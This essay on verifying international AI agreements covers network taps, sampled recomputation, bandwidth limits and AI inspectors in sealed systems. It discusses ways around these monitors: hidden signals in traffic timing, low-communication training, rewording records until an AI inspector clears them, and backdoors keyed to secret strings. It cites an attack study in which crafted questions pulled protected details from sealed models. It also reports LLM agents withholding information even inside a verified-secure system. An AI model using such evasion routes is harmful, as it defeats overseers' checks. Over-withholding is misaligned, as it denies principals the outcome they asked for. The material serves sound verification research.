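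One state could also go first. Once its device was running, a rival that wanted the agreement would do better to follow than to refuse. But a state that misjudged its rival would have exposed its secrets without getting the agreement.

Hoel and de Zeeuw's solution works less well for coordination technology. Cheap clean energy is worth adopting whatever other countries do, but a verification tool would bring no benefit to a state that adopted it alone, even if it cost nothing and revealed no secrets. Better research therefore can't remove the need for states to agree to adopt such a tool together.

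On the other hand, free-riding is less of a problem for two rivals than it was in Barrett's agreement, because either rival can end the deal by staying out. But a third country could still free-ride by continuing to train while the two hold back. If the two would keep their agreement anyway, that country benefits from their restraint without restraining itself, like the six outsiders in the first example.

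None of this helps with a party that prefers no agreement, such as a state that expects to win the race, because no amount of trust in its rival would change that preference. Hoel and de Zeeuw assume that every country is better off if all adopt than if none does, so their results don't cover such a state.

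## Research investment: what one side can build alone

Two rivals have to adopt a verification tool together, but most of the work on it happens beforehand, and one country or company can fund that work alone. Several research groups are developing a design that checks a data center by repeating a small part of its computing. One actor can build some parts of this system alone, but other parts require a chip maker's help or a rival's permission.

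### Repeating a sample of the work

Suppose again that two states have promised to stop training large models for a year but may keep running finished ones. A data center that keeps the promise spends its time answering customers' requests. A verifier could confirm this in five steps:

1. The prover declares its computing jobs, listing which model ran, with what code and on what data.
2. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, turn everything that passes into fingerprints, or hashes. As in the scheme of Harack and colleagues, these commit the prover to the data without revealing it. The verifier gets the hashes and the prover keeps the data.
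3. Some time later, the verifier picks records at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The prover sends that data to a guarded cluster, a small group of computers with no connection to outside networks. The cluster confirms that the data matches the hashes, then runs the declared jobs again and compares the results with the recorded ones.
5. Only a verdict leaves the cluster.

A state that trained a model overnight would have to declare the work as something else, such as customer requests. If the verifier picked one of those records to check, the guarded cluster would run the declared model on the declared requests, and its answers wouldn't match the traffic on the cable. The state couldn't invent matching data afterward, because the verifier would already have the hashes.

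*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement, which also avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust. It separates recording evidence from evaluating it, so the taps only have to compute hashes. They can therefore be very simple, which makes them easier to inspect for hidden functions. The complicated software runs in the guarded cluster, which handles only the records the verifier has drawn.

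Repeating a job exactly is difficult because chips round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The prover therefore has to record details such as how many requests the chips handled together. Otherwise, a repeat of the job may not match the original even when the prover was honest.

Network taps are cheap compared with the data centers they monitor. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center itself. Optical taps on the much busier connections inside the building would cost roughly 0.2–1.5%, even if they recorded only a random sample of the traffic. For a $10 billion data center, that is less than $1 million for the outer taps and $20 million to $150 million for the inner ones.

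Every instruction and result has to cross the boundary of the site, so the outer taps would be enough in theory, but a cheat may be able to hide messages in the timing or formatting of ordinary traffic. Cankaya therefore treats the inner taps as a further defense. They could rule out secret jobs that need many chips to work together, such as training a large model.

### How many records to check

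The verifier misses a violation only if every record it draws is clean. If a share f of the records break the rule, each draw is clean with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one violation in k draws is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Share of records that break the rule | 100 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
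|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

Three hundred random checks give the same assurance about a million records as about a billion, so the verifier's work need not grow with the data center. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty record takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records that are faulty.

The share has to be measured in chip time, though, rather than in log entries. One training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and still be a single entry in a log that also lists millions of short customer requests, so a verifier who drew entries at random would almost never pick it. The verifier should instead divide the work into equal slices of chip time and draw from those. If a state devoted a fifth of its chips to forbidden training, the verifier would then have a 96% chance of catching it within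 14 draws.

A data center with 10,000 chips does 240,000 chip-hours of work a day. Rerunning 300 one-chip-hour slices of that work would take 13 similar chips about a day, although the guarded cluster also needs enough chips to hold the largest model it has to rerun.

The formula assumes that the cluster recognizes every violation in the sample and never flags an honest prover. If it recognizes only half of the violations, the effective f falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. If one honest record in a thousand fails to match because of rounding or a faulty cable, an honest state has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 checks. Waiting for two mismatches before raising an alarm would reduce that risk to about 4%. But when f = 1%, a sample of 300 has only an 80% chance of containing two or more genuine violations, so the verifier would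 miss more cheating.

A single mismatch is a reason to look more closely, and the parties have to agree beforehand on how to do that. Engineers on one side can reduce the error rate by themselves, but they can't decide how many errors a rival government will tolerate.

Sampling covers only the sites that the prover has declared, so if a fifth of a country's chips are in a secret building, none of them will turn up in the sample. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts. The verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs came from the declared work, and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. It also has to account for all the computing in known data centers, and make sure that nobody has a hidden one or a large scattered collection of chips. Recomputation mainly serves the first part. It helps with the second because the guarded cluster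 can run agreed tests on a declared model, and with the third if the taps cover the whole site.

### Limiting the traffic between chips

A cruder method, which Scher and Thiergart suggested on theoretical grounds, is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. It relies on the fact that copies of a large model have to exchange corrections, called gradients, at every step of training but exchange little data during inference.

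Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried it on real chips in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They did the work in a research training program, supervised by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The first estimate was for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, its adjustable numbers. A full set of its gradients takes up about 1.3 terabytes, and each group of chips would have to send and receive that much at every training step, perhaps every ten seconds. A group of 72 chips answering requests with the same model would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, so training needs about 100,000 times as much communication. Under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending the gradients for a single step would take more than two weeks.

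The experiment was far smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and recorded the traffic between the servers while they ran different jobs.

| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second on average |
| Generating images | Bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Ordinary training, with two types of model | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
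| Training with a low-communication method | Mostly none, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |

The researchers concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would suit this equipment. It left room for all the inference jobs, including video, and would have kept the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. To simulate a prover trying to evade the limit, they used the low-communication method, which other researchers had already published. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still far exceeded the limit and the monitor caught them.

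The right bandwidth limit depends on the equipment and the model. By one estimate, 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would exceed 1 megabyte per second during normal use. Loading a model onto the chips would also exceed that rate, so the parties would have to allow exceptions, which a prover might abuse. But a limit many times higher could still work, because ordinary training needs much more bandwidth than inference.

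The method is attractive mainly because it is simple. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a small engineering team could install the software in a couple of person-weeks, with no new equipment. The verifier sees how much data moves but not its contents. In this version, however, the monitor is software running on the prover's own machines, so the prover could easily falsify its reports. A rival state would need hardware that the prover can't alter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype that enforces bandwidth limits in separate networking hardware.

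A more basic problem is that the method was designed for one kind of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, consists largely of inference and needs less of the traffic that the limit blocks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test the limit on this kind of training. IFP describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as a key driver of recent AI progress, so a limit that stops only the older kind of training might still let companies make their models considerably more capable. Better methods of training over slow connections could weaken the limit further.

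Recomputation could in principle cover reinforcement learning, because it checks what the chips computed instead of how much they communicated. But compared with bandwidth limits, it exposes more data to the guarded cluster and needs more equipment. The two methods can be combined, with bandwidth limits making large violations difficult and recomputation used to check for those that remain.

### Which parts need somebody else

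Many components of both systems are already made for other purposes. Cankaya notes that suppliers sell large numbers of optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber so that a second device can read it. Automated trading networks, including the one at the German stock exchange, use programmable tapping devices that can keep up with some of the fastest connections. A laboratory can buy such parts, connect them to its own servers and start testing.

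Copper connections are harder to tap because electrical signals are not as simple to split as light. Tapping them would require a modified switch or signal booster, and only the vendor can make that change. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. The table sorts the main components by how much of the work one actor can do.

| Component | What one actor can do alone | What it needs from others |
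|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of a site | Build them from available parts and test them on its own network | Permission to install them at the rival's sites |
| Taps inside a data center | Test them on its own optical cables | Help from hardware vendors for copper links, and access to the rival's sites |
| Guarded cluster | Write the software and repeat its own jobs | A location that both sides can guard |
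| Bandwidth limits | Measure its own traffic and try out different limits | Tamper-proof equipment on the rival's servers, and knowledge of their normal traffic |
| Security features in chips | Develop designs | Chip makers willing to adopt them |
| Search for hidden sites | Use satellites, spies and chip sales records | The rival's own inventory of chips, for a full count |

One actor can also play both roles. tomsmilton recalls that around 1990 Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to test whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A government could do the same in its own data centers, with one team trying to hide a training run and another trying to find it. The government would learn a good deal about its own exposure, the cost E in the earlier acceptance condition.

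But the exercise can't fully represent the rival. The home team knows its own hardware and programming habits, while the rival may use different chips and arrange its network differently. A network tap that works in every American data center may miss a connection in a Chinese one.

### What is ready and what still needs research

Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, those that rely on people are closest to being ready. States could set up whistleblower programs and interview employees without new technology. But nobody knows how well either would work. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and an interview depends on how well the employee lies.

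The layers that rely on equipment are further from ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every technical problem they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. They expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around both the devices attached to chips and the features built into the chips. Their conclusions rest on existing literature, their own analysis and 18 interviews with experts.

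Their list of open problems includes several that affect recomputation directly:

- Given the traffic inside a cluster, researchers need to show that the chips did only the declared work and nothing else.
- They need tests for code and data that a prover has designed to pass a partial rerun while concealing something.
- They need to predict how much power a given job should draw, so that a meter can reveal additional work.
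- Somebody has to build small clusters that both sides can guard, as well as enclosures that show when anyone has opened them.

A single well-funded laboratory could make progress on all of these except the shared guarding of a cluster. For security built into the chips themselves, however, engineers would have to be able to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, and the leading manufacturers would then have to adopt the new features. Owners might also have to replace their existing insecure chips.

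How long this will take is uncertain. Harack and colleagues expected a few years of intense work to be enough for their system of devices and a neutral data center. Paying for several attempts at once can shorten some of this work, but it helps less with problems that appear only after attackers have spent months with a finished device.

### How small the field is

tomsmilton estimates that about 15 full-time engineers in the world work on AI verification, in fewer than a dozen projects, and that fewer than three of the projects have more than five full-time staff. He puts total spending so far on technical research aimed at international coordination at less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. IFP's optimistic count was barely 50 people.

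These figures could both be right, because tomsmilton counts full-time engineers, while IFP counts people working on technical verification, which may include academics, part-time researchers and people who write designs but don't build hardware. If so, fewer than a third of the people in the field are full-time engineers.

As the head of Amodo, tomsmilton benefits if readers think that the field is tiny and that a modest grant would put its recipient in the lead. His two estimates are at least consistent with each other. Assuming an engineer costs £200,000 a year including equipment and overheads, 15 engineers cost £3 million a year, so £5 million to £15 million would pay for about two to five years of work at the field's present size.

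By either count, the field is small enough that money could probably speed up development considerably. A field of 15 engineers can't build taps, develop recomputation software, harden enclosures and attack its own designs all at once. Amodo alone lists projects on hashing network traffic, analyzing power use, designing taps and wiping chip memory, besides its pilot. If one important engineer leaves, a project may stop for months.

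The small size also limits how quickly the field can use new money. New engineers need training, and the people who could train them are now building the prototypes. Doubling the budget would probably not double the output in the first year.

### Proposals for spending more

IFP wants the US government to organize much of this research through an AI Verification Consortium. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models, would lead it together with industry. The consortium would decide which claims the tools should check and by when, give grants to technical teams, and advise diplomats on what is possible. According to IFP, no organization is currently responsible for making sure that verification tools are deployable if governments suddenly need them.

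With a budget and a list of tasks, the consortium could commission a specific laboratory to do each one. This would avoid the volunteer's dilemma, and developers would no longer have to guess which claims to work on.

IFP doesn't give a total cost for the consortium, but some of the parts have prices or precedents.

| Proposal | What it would pay for | Cost or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware testbeds | Equipment that teams can test, tamper with and break | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for one advanced server, over $3 million for a rack-scale system, and perhaps tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
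| Small prizes | Solutions to well-defined problems | A cryptography contest, ZPrize, that paid out more than $4 million |
| Adversarial contest | Small clusters on which teams try to cheat and to catch cheats | No estimate |
| DARPA program | Complete prototypes | No estimate |
| NSF program | The underlying science | Could use part of $1.5 billion already set aside for a wider initiative over ten years |

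DARPA is the US military's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds academic research. IFP proposes testbeds, contests, and a pilot data center whose whole workload outsiders could verify.

Testbeds look like the most useful early purchase. Researchers who can't afford a modern rack can't learn how a tap behaves on one, but many groups could share a testbed. IFP suggests that companies could donate the hardware. A cluster costing tens of millions of dollars would be a small expense for a large AI company, though it would probably exceed the world's total spending on the field so far, if tomsmilton's estimate is right.

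Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success. IFP suggests one for identifying what type of work a data center is doing from readings such as power and temperature, even if its owner tries to disguise it. Another could reward reducing the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require. These proofs let someone prove that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else. ZPrize entries made them between 2.3 and 11.3 times as fast on average, depending on the category, and up to 150 times as fast in one case. Sponsors pay only for results, but entrants have to cover their own costs up front, which favors teams that already have money and equipment.

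The adversarial contest addresses the harder problem of finding out whether a tool works. Each team would get its own cluster and agree to mock rules, such as a rule that it may run models but not train them. The organizers would reward teams that broke the rules without being caught and teams that proved another team's violation. IFP acknowledges that no contest could match what a major power's intelligence services might try against a real agreement. A contest would still remove weak designs earlier, and with less harm, than a failure in use would.

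Another weakness is that the consortium would be American. IFP concedes that the US government's involvement could make foreign governments trust the technology less, and that other governments should ideally take part or at least be able to see the research, but it decides that speed matters more. In the earlier timing model, with an average wait of five years for willingness, finishing the tool in year 1 instead of year 4 brought adoption forward from 6.2 years to 5.1. But if distrust of an American tool raised the average wait to 6.5 years, the faster tool would come into use after 6.6 years, slightly later than the slower tool would without that distrust. This is only an illustration, and a rival that built its own version of the design might not care who developed the original.

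Private donors already support some of this work on a small scale. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* records an approved grant for research on proving facts about AI training, such as how much computing it used. According to an AI-written review on the grant's page, proofs about the largest training runs will probably never be cheap enough to matter, but a negative result would still be useful. Such a result could save a larger program from spending years on the wrong approach, and a philanthropist may be more willing than a company to pay for it.

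### Project Vela and the test ban

IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent for its proposed DARPA program. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, started Vela in 1959, while the nuclear powers were still negotiating a test ban. A panel of scientists advising the White House had recommended a large research program because seismologists could not yet reliably tell underground explosions from earthquakes. IFP describes Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but that treaty was not signed until 1963.

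Vela had three branches: Vela Uniform worked on detecting underground explosions, Vela Sierra on detecting explosions in space from the ground, and Vela Hotel on detecting them from satellites. Vela Uniform paid for a worldwide network of about 120 seismograph stations with standard instruments, which earthquake scientists also used. Its researchers also tested a way to hide an explosion. In 1964 they set off a nuclear explosion in a salt dome in Mississippi, and two years later a smaller one in the cavity it had left, to measure how much the cavity muffled the signal.

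In 1962 Vela scientists reported that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than previously estimated. With fewer suspicious events to investigate, the United States lowered the number of inspections it demanded. By early 1963 it wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union was offering three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

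The two governments never closed that gap. Daley argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that both were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Vela's findings suggest that experts did influence the American number, though not enough to produce an agreement. The treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which Vela Uniform had been set up to detect.

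The United States already had ways other than Vela to detect atmospheric explosions, which the treaty banned. It had discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 from radioactive dust that an aircraft collected. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect and about ten weeks after it was signed, though the prospect of having them may have reassured some American skeptics before then.

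An agreement on underground tests took much longer. The superpowers signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974, 15 years after Vela began, and the comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996, 37 years after Vela began. Starting the research early gave negotiators better evidence throughout that time, but it did not lead to an early ban.

The United States could use Vela's satellites and seismographs without Soviet consent because they could gather evidence from outside the Soviet Union. AI researchers lack this advantage, since taps and guarded clusters have to operate inside the rival's data centers or on data that the rival hands over. These tools are more like the inspections over which the talks on a comprehensive test ban stalled.

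## Mediation tools that both sides must trust

A guarded cluster can repeat a computing job and compare the results, but some questions between rivals require judgment. If a laboratory describes a project as medical research, for example, somebody would have to read its plans, code and messages to decide whether the project is really an attempt to build a stronger general model. Finding terms that two governments could both accept also requires judgment. AI systems can do some of this reading and drafting, and one laboratory could build such a system alone. How much the rival has to trust the system depends on the job the parties give it.

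### Advisers, mediators and inspectors

An AI adviser works for one side. A government might use one to predict which limits its rival would accept, or to search a draft agreement for loopholes. It can develop and adopt the adviser without anyone else's consent. If the advice leads to an offer, the rival can judge the offer without knowing how the government arrived at it.

A mediator takes in information from both sides and proposes terms. Both sides have to take part, but either can reject the proposal. An inspector or arbiter requires more trust, because the parties have to agree in advance to accept its findings.

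| Role | Who must consent | What a party can check for itself | Harm if the system is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Its owner | The advice | The owner makes a poor offer |
| Mediator | Both sides | The proposed terms | One side gets worse terms, or both miss a possible deal |
| Inspector or arbiter | Both sides, before the result | The answer and its own evidence | A cheat passes, or an honest party takes the blame |

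### How an AI inspector would work

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose that a machine learning model serve as the trusted third party that rivals usually lack. In one of their examples, a regulator finds out whether a business stores customer data safely without seeing the business's code. Applied to the promise not to train large models, the procedure would go like this:

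1. The parties agree on a model, its exact instructions, the form of the evidence and the permitted answers. The instructions might be to answer YES if any record describes training above the agreed size, and NO otherwise.
2. They install the model in a sealed system, and each side confirms that the system holds the agreed model and instructions.
3. The prover sends in its confidential records in encrypted form, and the system decrypts them inside.
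4. The model reads the records and answers. A separate filter blocks everything except YES or NO.
5. Both parties receive the answer, and the system erases its working memory. The model can't change its own parameters, so it carries nothing over to the next case.

The verifier gets authentication by checking the model and instructions, and the prover gets certification from the filter and the erasure. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, and a number from 1 to 10 reveals at most 3.3 bits. But a verifier might still learn a lot from a thousand questions it chose, so the parties also have to limit the number of questions.

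Cryptography already lets several parties compute something together from private data without revealing the data. But they have to write their question as an exact mathematical function, and nobody knows how to do that for "Is this project a disguised attempt to train a larger model?" Running an AI model under cryptographic protection is possible but very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a method that takes about five minutes per token, which is a word or part of one.

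Shumailov and colleagues assume that the sealed system is secure and that the model retains nothing. They also assume that somebody has vetted the model and found it competent and free of known backdoors (hidden rules that change its behavior when a particular signal appears). They acknowledge that these guarantees are weaker than mathematical proofs, and that making sure a model works without bias remains a challenge.

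Their own test shows why competence needs checking. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, a thousand random networks of points and asked whether a proposed coloring gave two connected points the same color. The model approved only 14% of the correct colorings, and 17% of all the colorings it approved were wrong. An inspector with that record would refuse to clear most honest provers. Newer models would probably do much better, but the parties would still have to measure a model's errors on their own question.

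Duddu and He have built a working prototype. It runs small language models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas that other software on the machine can't read. In one task, users asked questions about a confidential document, and some worded their questions to extract protected names and details. Despite the sealed hardware, the models revealed these in their answers to between 57% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model. Extra training against such attacks cut the rate to 11–18%, and a second model that screened every answer and rewrote suspicious ones cut it to about 1%. If paraphrases and indirect hints are included, 1% to 5% of answers to hostile questions still leaked something.

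If each question independently carries a 3% risk of a leak, a hundred questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The researchers specified in advance which details were secret, and they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to screen answers and to judge whether paraphrases leaked. Any hint that Qwen3-8B can't detect would therefore be missing from the results. An inspector that can only answer YES or NO would leak far less than this prototype, which answers in ordinary sentences.

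Every user of the prototype has to trust the chip makers, which is a harder problem for rival states. China might not accept a digital signature from Intel or Nvidia as proof of what an American chip is doing. Duddu and He also leave out side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The nonprofit OpenMined used this kind of commercial technology in a recent demonstration. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers the technology good enough to start with for ordinary commercial models but warns against relying on it to keep state secrets from a great power.

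### Negotiating inside a sealed system

A sealed system could also host a negotiation. An inventor who wants an investor's money has to explain the idea first, but the investor can then use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into a sealed system. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the investor's agent evaluates it and offers a price. If both accept, the system releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes the whole session.

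Suppose the invention is worth 10 with outside investment and 4 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 4, and the investor gets 0. In the sealed system, the agents split the extra 6 equally, so the inventor gets 7 and the investor gets 3. Both gain, but both have to opt in, because if either refuses, they go back to 4 and 0.

An agent that reads everything can notice important facts that a proof of selected facts leaves out. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, then pays and learns that the product is an elephant. Similarly, an AI inspector with broad enough instructions could catch a violation that a narrow meter would miss.

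The scheme doesn't need perfect agents. A cap on the investor's budget limits overpayment, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. The hardware doesn't have to be perfect either, but it protects secrets only up to a certain value. To raise that value, the parties can divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each has a probability p of being caught and the penalty is C, stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

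k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.5 and C = 1, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth 1, while a scheme that takes three colluders can protect one worth 21. This assumes providers treat theft as a business decision, but a government could order its own companies to cooperate and shield them from punishment. If that makes C zero, the formula gives a safe value of zero for any number of providers.

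States would also get less from the system than inventors do. It can complete a sale because it holds both the invention and the payment, but it can't make a government keep a promise not to use its chips for training for a year. Two states could use the system to agree on terms, but they would still need some way to check compliance afterward.

The agents also have to use the protection. In theory, an inventor's agent should reveal everything once it is in a secure system. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten AI models as the inventor's agent, using ten inventions and a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything).

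| Information given to the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The system is not sealed | 0.30 |
| The system is sealed | 0.45 |
| The system is sealed, and a security check passes | 0.47 |
| The system is sealed, but a security check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than when they were simply told that the system was sealed. After a successful check, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure dropped by 0.53. The sealed system and the checks were simulated, and low disclosure may partly reflect a model's general caution. But Bottazzi and Park saw a similar problem when AI players negotiated in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. The players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances in sealed negotiations than in ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the players did not recognize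 the protection.

### The Habermas Machine

The agents in these experiments did not represent real people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups, usually of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election used these predictions to pick the top statements. The members then ranked those statements and criticized the winner, and the system wrote a revised version.

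In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants who had received instructions and could earn a bonus. They weren't professionals, so this was a fairly weak test of the machine.

Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question. This difference grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Results were similar to those of the main experiments in a representative sample of 200 people who met online for three weekly sessions.

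The evidence on fairness is encouraging but incomplete. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Based on a computer analysis of the text, their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human ones to express the writer's own opinion, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the group. In the representative sample, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers checked whether slanted statements had caused such shifts and found no significant link, though the test could have missed a weak effect.

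Mediating between rival governments would be much harder. The participants had little reason to lie, because no statement committed them to anything. The machine also doesn't check facts. Its use of rankings reduces the benefit of exaggerating how strongly one feels, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out, but a party can still submit a false ranking. With only two parties, there may also be no majority. If they rank the candidate statements in exactly opposite orders, the election is a tie, and the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule.

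### Why impartiality is hard to demonstrate

Engineers can test a sensor by running a known job and comparing the reading with the truth. They can test an AI inspector the same way, using records from each side that are already known to be honest or to contain violations. By the earlier rule of thumb, 300 correct answers in a row on one side's records would be strong evidence that the error rate for such records is below about 1%.

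These tests are much weaker against a deliberate backdoor. Suppose the developer has trained the model to answer NO whenever a record contains a secret string of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so even a billion random tests would cover less than 0.001% of them. A sensor can contain a hidden trick too, but engineers can make it simple enough to take apart. Harack notes that both sides can inspect ordinary computer code down to the byte. Nobody can yet inspect the billions of parameters in a large model that way.

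Bias can also be unintentional. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English or in other languages. For the same reason, an inspector trained mainly on English text might misread a Chinese engineer's notes and flag harmless work more often.

There may be no correct answer to test a mediator's proposals against. Suppose one state has 6 million advanced chips and the other has 2 million. A mediator could propose that both switch off half, which preserves the leader's three-to-one advantage, or that both keep 2 million, which removes it. Each proposal treats the two sides equally in some sense. If the leader's laboratory trained the mediator and the mediator proposed the first option, the other state would have good reason to be suspicious, even if the laboratory had done nothing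 wrong.

Suspicion can also make the tool work worse. Take the simple mediator described at the start, which compares a seller's lowest price with a buyer's highest. If the seller would accept 40 and the buyer would pay 60, a deal is possible. But if both fear that the mediator will leak their figures, the seller may enter 55 and the buyer 45, and the same software will wrongly report that no deal is possible. A mediator needs honest information, so its technical readiness depends partly on whether the parties accept it. Development and adoption are therefore harder to separate for mediation tools than for sensors such as power meters, whose readings distrust doesn't change.

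### Ways to make a model acceptable

The parties could choose the model together, with each side testing the candidates in private and rejecting any it distrusts. But they may reject every capable model and be left with a weak one. Private tests are also no better than public ones at finding a well-hidden backdoor.

They could instead use several models, including one from each side. The table assumes that an unrigged model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest provers, and that the models err independently. The last two columns show the results if one side has rigged its own model.

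| Rule for a finding of guilt | Violations caught | Honest provers accused | Violations caught if the prover's model always clears it | Honest provers accused if the verifier's model always accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two models | 81% | 0.25% | 0% | 5% |
| Either of two models | 99% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Two of three models | 97% | 0.7% | 81% | 10% |

With two models, either the prover can block every finding or the verifier can accuse at will. A third model limits the damage from one rigged model, but the parties must agree on who supplies it. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, and adding more would then help less than the table suggests.

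Another option is a model with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. Both sides could study it for as long as they liked and confirm that the sealed system was running an exact copy. Shumailov and colleagues think that full verification with today's sealed hardware practically requires an open model. But the prover could also run the inspector privately and keep rewording its records until the answer was NO. To make this harder, the parties could agree on a pool of open models and draw one at random after the prover had committed to its records, though wording that fools one model may fool others. Harack observes that a verifier may want to keep its tests secret for a similar reason, which is difficult if both sides have to approve the instructions.

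A neutral host could prevent one side from stealing the evidence or swapping the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a party that all participants trust to run the model fairly, and the neutral data center described earlier could also serve as host. Neither arrangement would correct a biased model, and one of the rivals might put pressure on the host.

Vaynman suggests that rivals build such tools jointly. If they trained a model together, each side could see what went into it. But they would have to share some knowledge of how to train good models and start cooperating before they had an agreement, so they would lose most of the advantage of being able to develop the tool alone.

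For some questions, the parties can avoid relying on the model's judgment by having it write a short program, which both sides could read before the sealed system runs it on the secret data. In the coloring test, Shumailov and colleagues noticed that models wrote correct checking programs more often than they checked the colorings correctly themselves. This method works only for questions precise enough to express in code, which excludes most of those that call for an AI inspector.

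A laboratory working alone can still do much of the engineering if it makes the model replaceable. Duddu and He ran their prototype with models from three developers and a screening model from a fourth. A laboratory could similarly build the sealed system, the answer filter and the erasure procedure, test them with its own models, and leave the rivals to agree on which model to put inside.

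## Open publication and trust in a rival's tool

In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors traveled to the United States to confirm that nuclear weapon components were genuine. Their hosts would not let them examine the components, but showed them a radiation detector whose green light meant the parts were real. One inspector replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who studies ways to verify disarmament, tells this story in an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website.

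In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser explains that a country that owns the weapon, builds the detector and controls the room can make the detector's light turn green whenever it wants. The inspectors could have brought their own detector, but then the Americans would have had reason to worry, because a detector that can recognize a warhead component can also record details of how it was made.

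### Authentication and certification

Authentication is the verifier's assurance that a device reports the truth and that nobody has altered it. Certification is the prover's assurance that the device reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. In weapons inspections, certification also covers safety, because foreign equipment must not endanger anyone near a warhead. (Usage varies. The UK government, in *UK arms control verification programme*, uses "equipment authentication" for approval by both sides.)

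A secret design can't give both the prover and the verifier good reason to trust the device. If the prover builds it, the prover knows what it records, but the verifier has only the prover's word that the light depends on a measurement. If the verifier builds it, the verifier can trust the reading, but the prover has to let a closed box of foreign electronics near its most valuable secrets, and testing the box from the outside can't rule out a backdoor.

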